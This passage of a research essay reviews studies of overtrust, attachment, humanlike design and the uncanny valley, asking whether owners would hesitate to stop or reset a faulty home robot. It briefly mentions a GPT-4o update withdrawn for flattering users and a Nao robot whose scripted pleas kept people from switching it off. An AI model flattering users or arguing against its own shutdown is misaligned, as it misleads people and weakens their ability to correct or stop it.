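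However, people may follow a robot without trusting it. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) points out that the researchers asked participants afterwards whether their decision to use the robot meant that they trusted it. The question may have nudged people towards saying yes and hidden their other reasons. Someone in an unfamiliar building might follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" because they assume the building's managers put it there and tested it.

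The robot also had few lifelike cues. It was a brightly coloured machine with red lights and white "arms" that served as pointers. The experiment therefore shows that people can overtrust a robot that looks like a machine. It didn't include a more humanlike robot for comparison, so it can't show whether people would trust one even more. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, describes the effect of human likeness on evacuees' decisions as still speculative.

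People also defer to robots in calmer settings. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a home healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants tended to go along with the robot, and most often explained the disagreement as the human misremembering or overlooking something. They did this whether the robot told them a little or a lot about how it was performing. Believing the robot can be reasonable, since its records may well be more accurate than a person's memory. But an owner who is used to her robot being right about her pills may also believe what it says about its own arm.

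### How much a human shape adds

Overtrust supports the case for less lifelike robots only if lifelike cues increase it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In a pilot study, Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply. One robot, TIAGo, has a partly human shape, and the other, a TurtleBot, is a small box on wheels. In a fire, 93 per cent said they would follow TIAGo and 79 per cent the TurtleBot. But when the robot asked for an identity document, 25 per cent said they would give it to TIAGo and 38 per cent to the TurtleBot.

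People's comments suggest that they judged whether the robot suited the job. TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, which helped in the fire scenario, while some people found the TurtleBot cute and unthreatening. In a third scenario, the robot said that a cleaning robot had malfunctioned and asked the viewer to unplug its internet cable. This is a kind of override, and more people agreed to it when the TurtleBot asked (88 per cent) than when TIAGo did (66 per cent). The paper gives one significance test for all the scenarios together, so the gap in each scenario is uncertain. Participants also only said what they would do.

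Other studies of obedience to robots have also had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people obeyed a robot security guard more often if they perceived it as more humanlike, and several in which human likeness made no significant difference.

The most informative experiment is a simulation of drone warfare, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They completed twelve rounds and were reminded that mistakes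 could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid in the room or the same humanoid projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Participants rated the physical robot as slightly more alive than the projected one, but it influenced their decisions no more than the projected one did.

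The second experiment, run online with 423 people, varied how humanlike the robot was. Each person saw one of three robots on screen: the humanoid from the first experiment, which spoke, gestured and changed its expression; a motionless machine with a camera, which said the same things; or an identical-looking machine that gave its opinions in a text box. The table shows how often people gave way when each robot disagreed with them, and how alive and intelligent they rated it from 1 to 5.

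| Robot | Identifications reversed | Perceived animacy | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 67.9% | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| Machine that spoke | 68.9% | 3.08 | 4.17 |
| Machine that used text | 65.1% | 2.78 | 3.97 |

Adding a humanoid body and gestures to a machine that already spoke did not increase its influence. When the machine disagreed with them, people reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time if it used only text, 68.9% if it spoke, and 67.9% if it spoke and had a humanoid body and gestures. For decisions about killing, the humanoid's advantage over the text-only machine was on the borderline of statistical significance, and the speaking machine had no significant advantage.

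Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike conversation can modestly increase trust in an AI, largely regardless of whether it has a humanlike body. They think a humanoid might have more influence in a social task, such as judging someone's intentions, because a face could suggest that it has the relevant skill. They also argue that even a small effect deserves attention when lives are at stake. But most of the problem would remain if designers removed every humanlike feature the researchers tested.

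Giving way to the robot made participants much less accurate. In the second experiment, they initially identified 65 per cent of the images correctly. Because the robot disagreed at random, it was wrong in about 65 per cent of the disagreements, so someone who always gave way would have been right in only about 35 per cent of them. When the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

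Even so, changing their answers would have made sense if the robot had been better at the task than the participants were. On average they believed it was, and they never learned whether an answer had been right. Those who thought the robot more intelligent also changed their answers more often, which suggests that the problem is an inflated impression of competence. The owner of the home robot is in a better position, because its maker has clearly warned her and she does not have to rely on a half-remembered image.

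### What an appearance promises

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks designers create such impressions through a robot's looks. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), he writes that a robot's visual appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". The Roomba is a flat disk, so nobody expects it to climb stairs or clean windows. Its handle correctly suggests that a person can pick it up. Brooks advises makers to deliver what a robot's appearance promises, or slightly more.

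Brooks is concerned about disappointed customers, but his idea also applies to safety. A hand with five fingers may lead an owner to assume that the robot can sense how hard to grip, as a person can. She could then let a child hold the robot's hand, which she would never allow with a steel clamp, and she would have less reason to take a warning about the arm seriously. This is plausible, but his law is based on decades of selling robots, not on an experiment, and his examples are more about what a machine can physically do than whether people would stop it.

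Brooks also describes cases where people did not hesitate to override a machine but were unable to. Driverless cars in American cities have driven into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters could neither move the cars nor communicate with them, and when the cars blocked a junction, everyone had to wait for a remote operator to notice. The firefighters needed a control they could use. They had no misplaced trust in the cars or affection for them, so making the cars look less alive would not have helped.

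His law also weakens the safety argument. If a lifelike appearance raises expectations, a robot that fails to meet them should lose its owner's trust, making the owner more willing to intervene.

### When lifelike robots make people suspicious

An experiment published in July 2026 gives some support to that idea. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people talk face to face with Pepper, the humanoid that Riddoch and Cross asked people to hit. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Half of the 50 participants, all men, met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while the other half met one that said the same things but did not move. A hidden operator controlled both.

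Each man chatted with the robot and then made decisions with it, such as which of three objects would be most useful on a desert island. The robot argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded whether he changed his mind. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply for both versions.

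A sensor on each man's forehead tracked activity in brain regions that people use to notice broken expectations and work out what others intend. When the expressive robot made mistakes, these regions became more active and worked together more closely. These changes predicted higher oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, and higher oxytocin in turn predicted lower trust in the robot and less influence from it. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless robot. They think people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

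Published accounts disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the researchers, is more cautious. It reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the brain processed the error. The cautious account is the better one to rely on, especially because the evidence linking brain responses to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of young men interacting with one model of robot.

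An owner may therefore become wary of a lively robot that starts behaving oddly, and that should make it easier to override the robot. But Pepper's mistakes were rude or illogical, and easy to notice in conversation. If a robot's arm closes too hard once a month but the robot is charming the rest of the time, its owner may not become wary. The staged fire also showed that people can follow a robot minutes after seeing it make a mistake. The two experiments differed in the danger, the time pressure and the kind of mistake, so it's hard to say which better predicts how owners would respond to a faulty robot at home.

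Humanlike features can also lower trust before anything goes wrong. Roesler and Onnasch (2020), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, had 44 people assemble Lego parts that an industrial robot arm handed to them. For some participants, a screen above the arm showed moving eyes, and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. The others saw the manufacturer's logo and read that the robot was a tool. On average, participants rated "Tom" 74 per cent reliable and the tool 83 per cent, although the robot did the same work in both cases.

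The difference did not show in people's behaviour. They spent about as long assembling and checking the parts with either robot, although the researchers had expected those who trusted their robot more to check less. Participants also did not rate Tom as more humanlike than the tool, so it is unclear why they thought Tom was less reliable. A later study of 51 people, *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), found no difference in general trust between robots described in human terms and robots described in technical terms. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, also a later study, reports a similar result with 65 people in a virtual factory.

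People also differ in how they react to a robot's face. *Human-robot interaction*, a study of robots' looks, asked people whether they would trust a pictured robot, then showed them a version with a face. Of the 37 who had trusted the first version, 20 became distrustful or unsure, but about half of those who had been unsure about the first version now said they would trust it. *Advanced robotics and automation*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), offers a possible reason for the lost trust. It warns that humanlike features influence what operators expect, and that a robot that can't meet those expectations may irritate them or seem less reliable.

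If people think an arm without eyes is more reliable than one with eyes, removing the eyes to prevent overtrust could instead increase it. The difference in the industrial study was modest and did not change what people did, so it is no reason to put faces on machines. It does suggest that makers should test how a design affects trust rather than assume that a plainer machine is safer.

### Robots that soldiers mourned

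Attachment differs from trust because an owner can know exactly how unreliable her robot is and still not want to lose it. Military bomb-disposal crews are a hard test of whether attachment interferes with the work, since their robots exist to take the blast in place of a person. For *The Quiet Professional*, a 2013 doctoral dissertation, Carpenter interviewed 23 US explosive ordnance disposal personnel about the robots they used every day.

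Carpenter told University of Washington Magazine that the operators all clearly regarded the robot as a tool, yet struggled with how to interact with it. The University of Washington's press release about the research, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, reports that crews felt frustration, anger and even sadness when a robot was destroyed. Some operators felt the robot was an extension of themselves. According to The Christian Science Monitor, soldiers' robots have received 21-gun salutes and Purple Hearts, the medal for troops wounded or killed in action.

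The crews told Carpenter that their attachment did not affect their performance. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* notes that the robots of the time looked nothing like people or animals, but that the military was moving towards ones that did. Carpenter wondered whether a soldier who treated one of these newer robots like a pet or a partner might hesitate to use it when he should.

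Her interviews do not settle that question, because professionals may be reluctant to admit that they hesitated, or may not have noticed, and nobody timed their decisions. Still, people who felt sad about losing a robot had been willing to send it towards a bomb, so people can be attached to a robot and still act decisively. The interviews also show that attachment does not depend on a lifelike appearance. Crews grieved for machines on tracks, probably because of what they had been through together, which a plainer design can't change.

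### Owners who lost a robot or a chatbot

Private owners grieve too, and some try hard to keep their robots working. After Sony stopped repairing its first Aibo robot dogs in 2014, former Sony engineers began mending them with parts from other Aibos. A Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for the donor dogs before technicians took them apart. The funerals show how much the dogs meant to people, but they also helped owners let go of the dogs.

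For the family whose robot has a faulty arm, exchanging the robot would be as great a loss as resetting it, because the replacement would have no memories of their time together. An attached owner might therefore press the stop button readily but still hesitate to send the robot back.

Owners of Moxie, a small talking robot that helped children practise social skills, had no choice when its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing for lack of money. The robots would stop working without the company's servers. Parents posted videos of their children crying, and Embodied provided a letter to help families explain the news. Later it released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers.

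The children's distress was real, but it could not keep Moxie's servers running. The software matters more for safety than the distress does. No fault caused Moxie's closure, but if a maker withdrew a dangerous robot, similar software would let devoted owners keep using it, and the maker could no longer disable it remotely.

These cases show distress and efforts to save machines that were not known to be dangerous, but none shows that attachment delayed a stop that safety required. Such delays may still happen, since nobody seems to have looked for them where they would be likely to occur. A manufacturer that issued a safety reset could compare how quickly new and long-standing owners carried it out. It would need the same comparison for a product that people do not get attached to, since long-standing owners may respond more slowly because they read fewer of the company's messages.

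The closest known case of a delayed shutdown involves a chatbot with no body. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users campaigned to get it back under the slogan #keep4o, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and the campaign helped keep it available for about six months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, according to the company, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

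It is open to dispute whether this stop was needed. OpenAI presented the original change as a product improvement, not a safety recall. But it had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, for being too flattering, and bereaved families have sued the company, alleging that the model contributed to suicides. If the model was harmful, users' attachment prolonged its use. Besides affection, some users wanted to keep the model because they preferred its writing or had built their work around it. Users also succeeded by putting pressure on a company, which is very different from an owner hesitating to press a robot's stop button. GPT-4o had no face, fur or limbs, so people's attachment to it came from the conversation, which a home robot with a plain metal body could offer just as well.

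## The uncanny valley and the effects of humanlike design

Some owners grow so fond of a machine that they hold a funeral for a robot dog or campaign to keep a chatbot. But some people find very humanlike robots creepy. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that liking for a robot rises with human likeness, then drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect. If it is right, makers who want to sell robots may stop short of full human likeness even if no rule requires it. A robot in the valley might also be easier to switch off, because people would not be fond of it.

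### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, published the idea of the uncanny valley in an obscure Japanese journal in 1970. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the first English translation he authorised, plots the "affinity" people feel for a thing against how humanlike it is. Mori based the curve on personal experience and conjecture, not data. An industrial robot arm scores low on both measures. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill, and Mori notes that children seem deeply attached to such toys. After the first peak, affinity drops into the valley. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with veins and fingerprints, which seems real until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip. Healthy people are at the second peak, on the far side of the valley.

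Mori thought that movement made the peaks higher and the valley deeper. An industrial robot that is switched off is "just a greasy machine", he wrote, but people start to feel some affinity for it when its gripper moves like a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes eerier when it moves. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. When it smiled at half the intended speed, it looked creepy instead of happy.

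Mori also marked death on the graph, as a fall from the second peak to the bottom of the valley. By the same reasoning, a convincing android would resemble a corpse when switched off, whereas a factory arm would still look like a machine. Mori did not draw that conclusion himself, and Oberlender and Erel's study of a limp industrial arm suggests that the difference may be smaller.

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a robot is moderately humanlike and people quite like it. He also suggested deliberately nonhuman designs. His examples were eyeglasses, which look nothing like eyeballs but can be charming, and a wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, which had beautiful curves and disturbed nobody. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) reads Mori as holding that only humanoid robots, which people can easily tell from humans, evoke affinity without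 risking eeriness, and that androids, which closely imitate human appearance, always run that risk.

### Why a near-human robot might disturb people

One explanation for the uncanny valley is that the robot's features do not match, as when it has realistic skin but glassy eyes, or a metal face and a human voice. Another is that people cannot easily tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine, and find the uncertainty unpleasant. A third is that people attribute a mind to the robot, and a machine that seems to feel may be disturbing whatever it looks like.

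*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 17 articles that met its standards, out of 550 search results. The evidence favoured mismatched features as the explanation for unease. All four relevant studies supported the idea that inconsistent realism causes unease. In two experiments that varied the realism of faces and eyes separately, people reacted worst when the difference between the two was greatest. Three out of four studies supported a related idea, that odd features are more disturbing on a humanlike face. For example, artificially enlarged eyes bothered people most on fully human faces. Two studies tested whether difficulty in categorising causes unease, and neither supported it, though two studies are too few to rule it out.

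*Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) later compared nine types of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of image for eeriness and coldness. Two theories did best, each correctly predicting eight of the nine significant effects. According to one, the brain processes a face as an arrangement of parts, so small errors in the arrangement stand out. According to the other, unusual features disturb people, especially on something that looks human.

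If these explanations are right, a designer can eliminate eeriness and keep lifelike cues, as long as the cues match. A cartoon face with a cartoon voice meets this condition as well as a steel box with a synthetic voice does.

The explanation based on attributed feelings comes from Gray and Wegner (2012), who found that people were unnerved by machines that could feel and by humans who could not. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) reports that Gray and Wegner's materials included videos of an android, a photograph of a man and a written description of a supercomputer. The written description had no face, so mismatched features cannot explain the unease it caused. Another team later replicated the findings.

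If this explanation is right, eeriness may not make robots easier to switch off. People seem more reluctant to harm things they credit with feelings, so crediting a robot with feelings may make it both creepier and harder to switch off.

### Where the valley appears

The best-known evidence from real robots comes from *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016). Mathur and Reichling collected photographs of 80 real robot faces, using objective criteria so that they could not pick faces to suit the theory, and asked people how likeable each one was. Likeability followed Mori's curve, with a clear valley among nearly human faces. They found a similar valley in a second set of faces, which they edited to control the differences. Mathur described looking at the least likeable robots to *Discover* as "a complex feeling of revulsion and creepiness".

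Mathur and Reichling also had people play an investment game, deciding how much money to entrust to each robot. The effect was much weaker in this game, and the researchers say only that the valley may subtly alter how people trust a robot.

Their result differs from that of the review by Kätsyri and colleagues, which found an uncanny valley in only one of eight studies that could have shown one. That study used pictures of prosthetic hands, which were Mori's example. In seven of nine studies, people simply responded more favourably as the images became more humanlike.

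Diel and colleagues then pooled 247 results from 72 studies and found a large effect: people rated uncanny images worse than comparison images by an average of 1.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). If one person rated an uncanny image and another rated a comparison image, the uncanny one would get the worse rating about three times in four. The size of the effect depended on how researchers produced the images.

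| Kind of image | Average effect, in standard deviations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with distorted features | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| One figure drawn more or less realistically | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
| Blends between two pictures | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |
| Animals, however altered | 1.94 | 1.28 to 2.60 |

The true effect is probably smaller than the average suggests. The least precise studies reported effects more than twice as large as the rest, and the average fell to 0.68 when the researchers removed the least precise quarter or so. They also had to leave out 26 studies that did not report enough figures, mostly for results that were not significant. They still concluded that the effect is real after checking for signs of selective publication.

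The two reviews disagree partly about blended pictures, which morph a robot or cartoon face into a human one in small steps. Blends of very different faces often produce a valley, while blends of similar faces usually don't. Kätsyri and colleagues suspect that the software causes this, since a halfway blend of two different faces can have blurred patches and double outlines that would look unpleasant on anything. Diel and colleagues accept that such flaws matter but suggest that two similar faces may also be too close in human likeness for the valley to fall between them. The reviews also covered different studies. Several of the stronger results on real robots, including Mathur and Reichling's, came out after Kätsyri's review.

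Photographs of existing robots do not have blending flaws, but they differ in lighting, expression and much else. When Diel and colleagues included only studies with standardised photographs, the effect was 0.82 and no longer significant. Only three studies qualified, so this result weakens the evidence but does not overturn it.

The evidence is thinnest for robots that people meet in person. The meta-analysis could include only one paper with face-to-face encounters, and that paper did not yield a significant effect. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a separate meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, covered only real robots, shown in person, on video or in photographs. It combined 131 ratings from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, all using the Godspeed questionnaires for human likeness and likeability. Liking rose with human likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters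 of the way up the scale without dropping. The researchers could not have found a drop, because most of the robots used in studies are not humanlike enough to reach the valley. Hardly any in this analysis scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness.

Mori's claim that movement deepens the valley has less support. People rated moving robots about a third of a point more humanlike than still ones on the five-point scale, but did not like them any more or less. Movement did not change the shape of the curve either, though only 19 of the 131 ratings were of still robots. Kätsyri and colleagues found no sound study in which movement deepened the valley.

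The uncanny valley is therefore well supported for pictures of faces, especially faces with visible flaws, but poorly tested for robots that people meet in person. It matters for the home robot with the faulty arm only if the maker plans to give it a realistic human face. A white plastic head with two camera eyes doesn't look nearly human enough to produce the effect.

### Liking, trust and getting the job done

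Most choices about humanlike design concern robots that aren't humanlike enough to reach the uncanny valley, and people generally respond better to these robots when they have human features. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized positive effect overall, including on how much people liked and trusted robots. It found no benefit for task performance or for how safe people felt, and no increase in empathy.

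The benefit also depended on the robot's job. Humanlike features consistently helped with social robots, whose work is mostly interacting with people. The results were less consistent for service and industrial robots, which fits the lower reliability ratings people gave "Tom", the industrial arm with eyes.

People's stated preferences vary with the task too. Scientific American's *What Should a Robot Look Like?* describes a Georgia Tech study in which 64 people, half aged 65 to 75 and half aged 18 to 23, looked at photographs of robots, humans and mixtures of the two. Participants preferred a robotic face on a robot that does chores, but both age groups preferred a humanlike one for conversation and games. Participants disagreed about a robot that would bathe them. Some associated a human face with nursing and trust, while others did not want anything humanlike to see them undressed. Most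 of the older adults preferred a human appearance overall, and they liked the mixed faces least.

Plainer design is therefore a drawback mainly for social robots. People will probably like a companion robot less if its maker removes its face, but a factory that removes the eyes from a robot arm has little reason to expect its staff to work less well.

The meta-analysis has mixed implications for safety. A gain in trust is good if people had trusted the robot too little and dangerous if they already trusted it too much, and we cannot tell which from an average over many robots. The lack of an effect on empathy is more reassuring, because it suggests that human features do not reliably make people feel for a robot. However, most of the studies measured how people perceived robots, and far fewer measured what people did.

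### The robot's design and the person looking at it

If human features do not reliably increase empathy, something else must explain why some people feel so much for their robots. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) compared how empathy was affected by the robot's design and by the observer's tendency to anthropomorphise. They wanted an ordinary task, because earlier experiments had mostly asked people to hit, sacrifice or abandon a robot.

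In an online experiment, 180 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of six disks from one peg to another. A robot on video showed them each of the 63 moves. Half the participants saw Pepper, which looked at the pegs and pointed to them, and the other half saw Panda, an industrial arm. The researchers also varied how they introduced the robot. Some participants read about "Charlie", who likes helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends, while others read about the robot's sensors and dimensions.

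Afterwards, participants could write in a guestbook for the robot, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or finish. The researchers counted the guestbook and the petition as empathic choices. Of the 90 people who worked with Pepper, 59 made an empathic choice, compared with 52 of the 90 who worked with Panda, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Scores on an empathy questionnaire were slightly higher for Pepper (2.05 against 1.87 on a scale from 0 to 4), but neither this difference nor the effect of the introduction was significant.

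The participants' tendency to anthropomorphise accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in empathy scores, while the robot's appearance accounted for about 2 per cent. Hromatko and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked people about deactivating a home robot.

Schömbs and colleagues present this result as exploratory, with good reason. The anthropomorphism questionnaire asked, for example, how far an average robot has consciousness, and the empathy questionnaire asked how people would react if the robot were upset. Anyone who thinks robots have feelings is likely to score high on both. The choice at the end was also an odd test of empathy, since many people who signed the petition said they wanted a more efficient robot. When the researchers used only the six questions about recognising and sharing the robot's feelings, Pepper did score significantly higher than Panda.

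It is therefore quite possible that appearance has a small effect. Even that would matter to a company that sells a million robots, because the company can change the robot's design but not its customers' tendencies. If those tendencies explain most of the difference, though, warnings and controls also have to work for people who feel for a plain robot.

Participants also rated the Panda arm as more competent than Pepper (78 out of 100 versus 69). Both robots gave the same instructions, so Panda's plainer looks may have made it seem more capable. This adds to the tentative evidence from industrial arms that a plainer design can increase overtrust.

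### Less uncanny is not less alive

Designers who worry about the valley usually choose large eyes, simple features and rounded shapes, which look friendly and are easy to tell from a human face. They rarely build a plain box. Mori's advice leads directly to these friendly designs, since the toys on the first peak of his curve are not eerie and children love them.

Realistic animals are not a safe alternative. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, altered pictures of animals produced a larger effect than the average for all images, though only four studies used them. A robot cat with almost perfect fur may disturb people as much as an android. This gives designers a reason to make robotic animals more stylised, but not to make them seem less like animals.

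Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes University of Glasgow research from October 2026. Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip began with Qoobo, a soft cushion with a swinging tail and no face. They gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that overlaid one of five faces on the cushion: an animal, a robot, an emoji, an anime character or just a pair of eyes. Each face came with one of five kinds of sound, including cat noises, human vocal sounds, music and "animalese", the nonsense speech of characters in a Nintendo game. Volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly each expressed emotion, how much empathy it evoked and how well its parts went together.

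Animal faces with animal sounds ranked highly on the robot, a cushion with a tail, and anime faces ranked just as highly. Yip said that anime faces could express more than an animal's face "in a way that didn't feel uncanny", and that participants still felt the robot could be a pet-like creature. Faces did more than sounds to convey emotion and create a connection. People found human sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds but liked the human ones less.

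The anime face is a success by Mori's standard because it is expressive without being eerie. But it may be a step backwards by the standard of the safety argument, because adding a face to the cushion makes people feel empathy for it and see it as something like a pet. The researchers wanted that result, since they were looking for designs that would make the robots feel more like real creatures.

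The study was small, and volunteers saw the faces only in a headset. They ranked the designs against one another, so the rankings can't show how alive any design seemed, and nobody asked the volunteers to switch the robot off. Pet owners were more likely than other people to treat the animal-like versions as real pets, but also more likely to treat the robot-like faces as machines, which suggests that a machine-like face can still signal that a robot is a machine.

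The robot Nao was the most common in the meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, accounting for a third of the ratings, and people liked it significantly more than the average robot. It is small, rounded and obviously a machine, so it falls well outside the uncanny valley. Yet its pleas still kept some people from switching it off in Horstmann's experiment.

Some designs are neither eerie nor lifelike, such as Mori's examples of eyeglasses and a wooden hand, or a well-made robot vacuum cleaner. But cute designs also avoid the uncanny valley, and people tend to like them more. Anyone who wants robots to seem less alive therefore needs a reason other than avoiding the valley.

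### Would people be quicker to stop an eerie robot?

Some designers might draw the opposite lesson and leave a robot slightly creepy, so that nobody hesitates to turn it off. Mori's speculation about eeriness gives the idea some support. He thought the feeling was part of the instinct for self-preservation and probably protected people from nearby dangers, such as corpses and members of other species. A feeling that warns people of danger could plausibly make them more willing to stop a machine.

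The little evidence on behaviour does not support this. The studies that Diel and colleagues collected used fourteen indirect measures of unease in addition to ratings. People spent less time looking at uncanny figures and tended to choose other figures when they could. But they did not cut encounters short significantly more often, and they did not entrust significantly less money to uncanny figures in the investment game. When people did end an encounter, boredom was a stronger reason than feeling unnerved. None of the fourteen measures involved switching off, resetting or overriding a robot.

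A robot's eeriness can affect how people judge its decisions. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), 624 people each saw a picture of a man or one of four robots, two of them creepy, and then judged that agent's decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. They condemned the sacrifice more when a creepy robot chose it than when a pleasant-looking robot or the man did. But they gave creepy robots more approval for refusing the sacrifice, so a creepy appearance did not make people judge every decision more harshly. The effect disappeared in a second study that used only symbolic faces. Participants only rated decisions the robot had already made and had no chance to stop it.

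The survey by Hromatko and colleagues comes closer to a test because some of its robot faces were ambiguous. The robot's face made no significant difference, but a moving robot with a near-human face might still affect people more strongly.

Even if eeriness made people more willing to stop a robot, it would be a poor safety feature. They would be as willing to stop a working robot as a faulty one, so an owner might switch off a robot that was reminding her to take her heart medicine. Eeriness could also keep people away from a robot they need to stop. The owner has to walk up to the home robot and press a button to reset it, and someone who finds it repulsive may prefer to shut the door and deal with it later. Gray and Wegner's work suggests that the robot might be creepy because it seems to have feelings, in which case she may also pity it.

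A switch-off study that compared a near-human robot with less human ones could settle much of this, especially if it recorded both how long people take to approach each robot and how long they take to switch it off.

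## The ethical rule against deceptive appearance

Some critics would object to lifelike robots even if nobody hesitated to switch them off, because they think the design deceives users about what a machine is, feels or can do. The best-known rule against deceptive design is the fourth of five principles of robotics that came out of a British meeting in 2010.

### What the fourth principle forbids

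In September 2010 the EPSRC and its sister council for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who attended, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials worried the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked the academics for a document, but they wanted something to show for their time, and they published a set of principles online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them with small corrections. The principles are addressed to the people who design, sell and use robots.

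The fourth rule has two versions. The "semi-legal" one states that robots are manufactured artefacts and "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users ...". The version for general readers rules out using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users, but does not mention transparency.

On a close reading, the rule bans only deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable people. A robot seal that comforts a hospital patient may give a false impression without exploiting anyone. A robot that professes love to a healthy, well-informed adult to sell her an upgrade exploits her, but she may not count as vulnerable. Neither case clearly breaks the rule, so it can't be a general ban on lifelike design.

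The drafters' commentary confirms this. They welcomed robot toys that give comfort and some companionship to people who cannot keep pets, and thought it permissible, sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence. They worried that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that the robot has needs or desires, and that the family would then pay to satisfy them.

The drafters meant the clause on transparency to let anyone who owns or deals with a robot find out what it really is, and perhaps what its maker built it to do. Although the clause does not mention exploitation, they did not mean that anyone should be able to see at a glance that a robot is a machine, which would have made realistic fur suspect. They called their aim being able to "lift the curtain", after *The Wizard of Oz*, and wondered whether robots should carry visible bar codes or whether owners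 should be able to look up a robot's functions in a register. They found this principle the hardest of the five to put into words.

On that reading, a robot with fur, a heartbeat and pleading eyes could comply by having a code on its belly. The principle therefore requires disclosure and restricts the use of claimed feelings to exploit people, but it does not require plainer bodies or movement.

That offers little help to the family whose robot has a faulty arm. The owner already knows it is a machine, and the information in a bar code would not make the reset easier for her. The fifth principle, that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, might help her more. The drafters suggested a register like the one for cars, which would also let a maker trace owners who had not responded to a safety notice.

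The drafters meant the principles to inform debate, not to serve as hard-and-fast laws. *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, evidence that co-drafter Winfield gave to a parliamentary inquiry in 2016, describes a process in which ethics shapes technical standards and those standards then support regulation.

### Bryson's case against robots that attract moral concern

According to Bryson, the academics at the retreat agreed unanimously that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to see themselves in machines. She thought this confusion would let companies and governments manipulate people, for instance by blaming a robot for harm its maker or operator had caused. Transparency was meant to stop owners from investing too much in their robots. Her example is an owner who hires a house-sitter so the robot won't be lonely.

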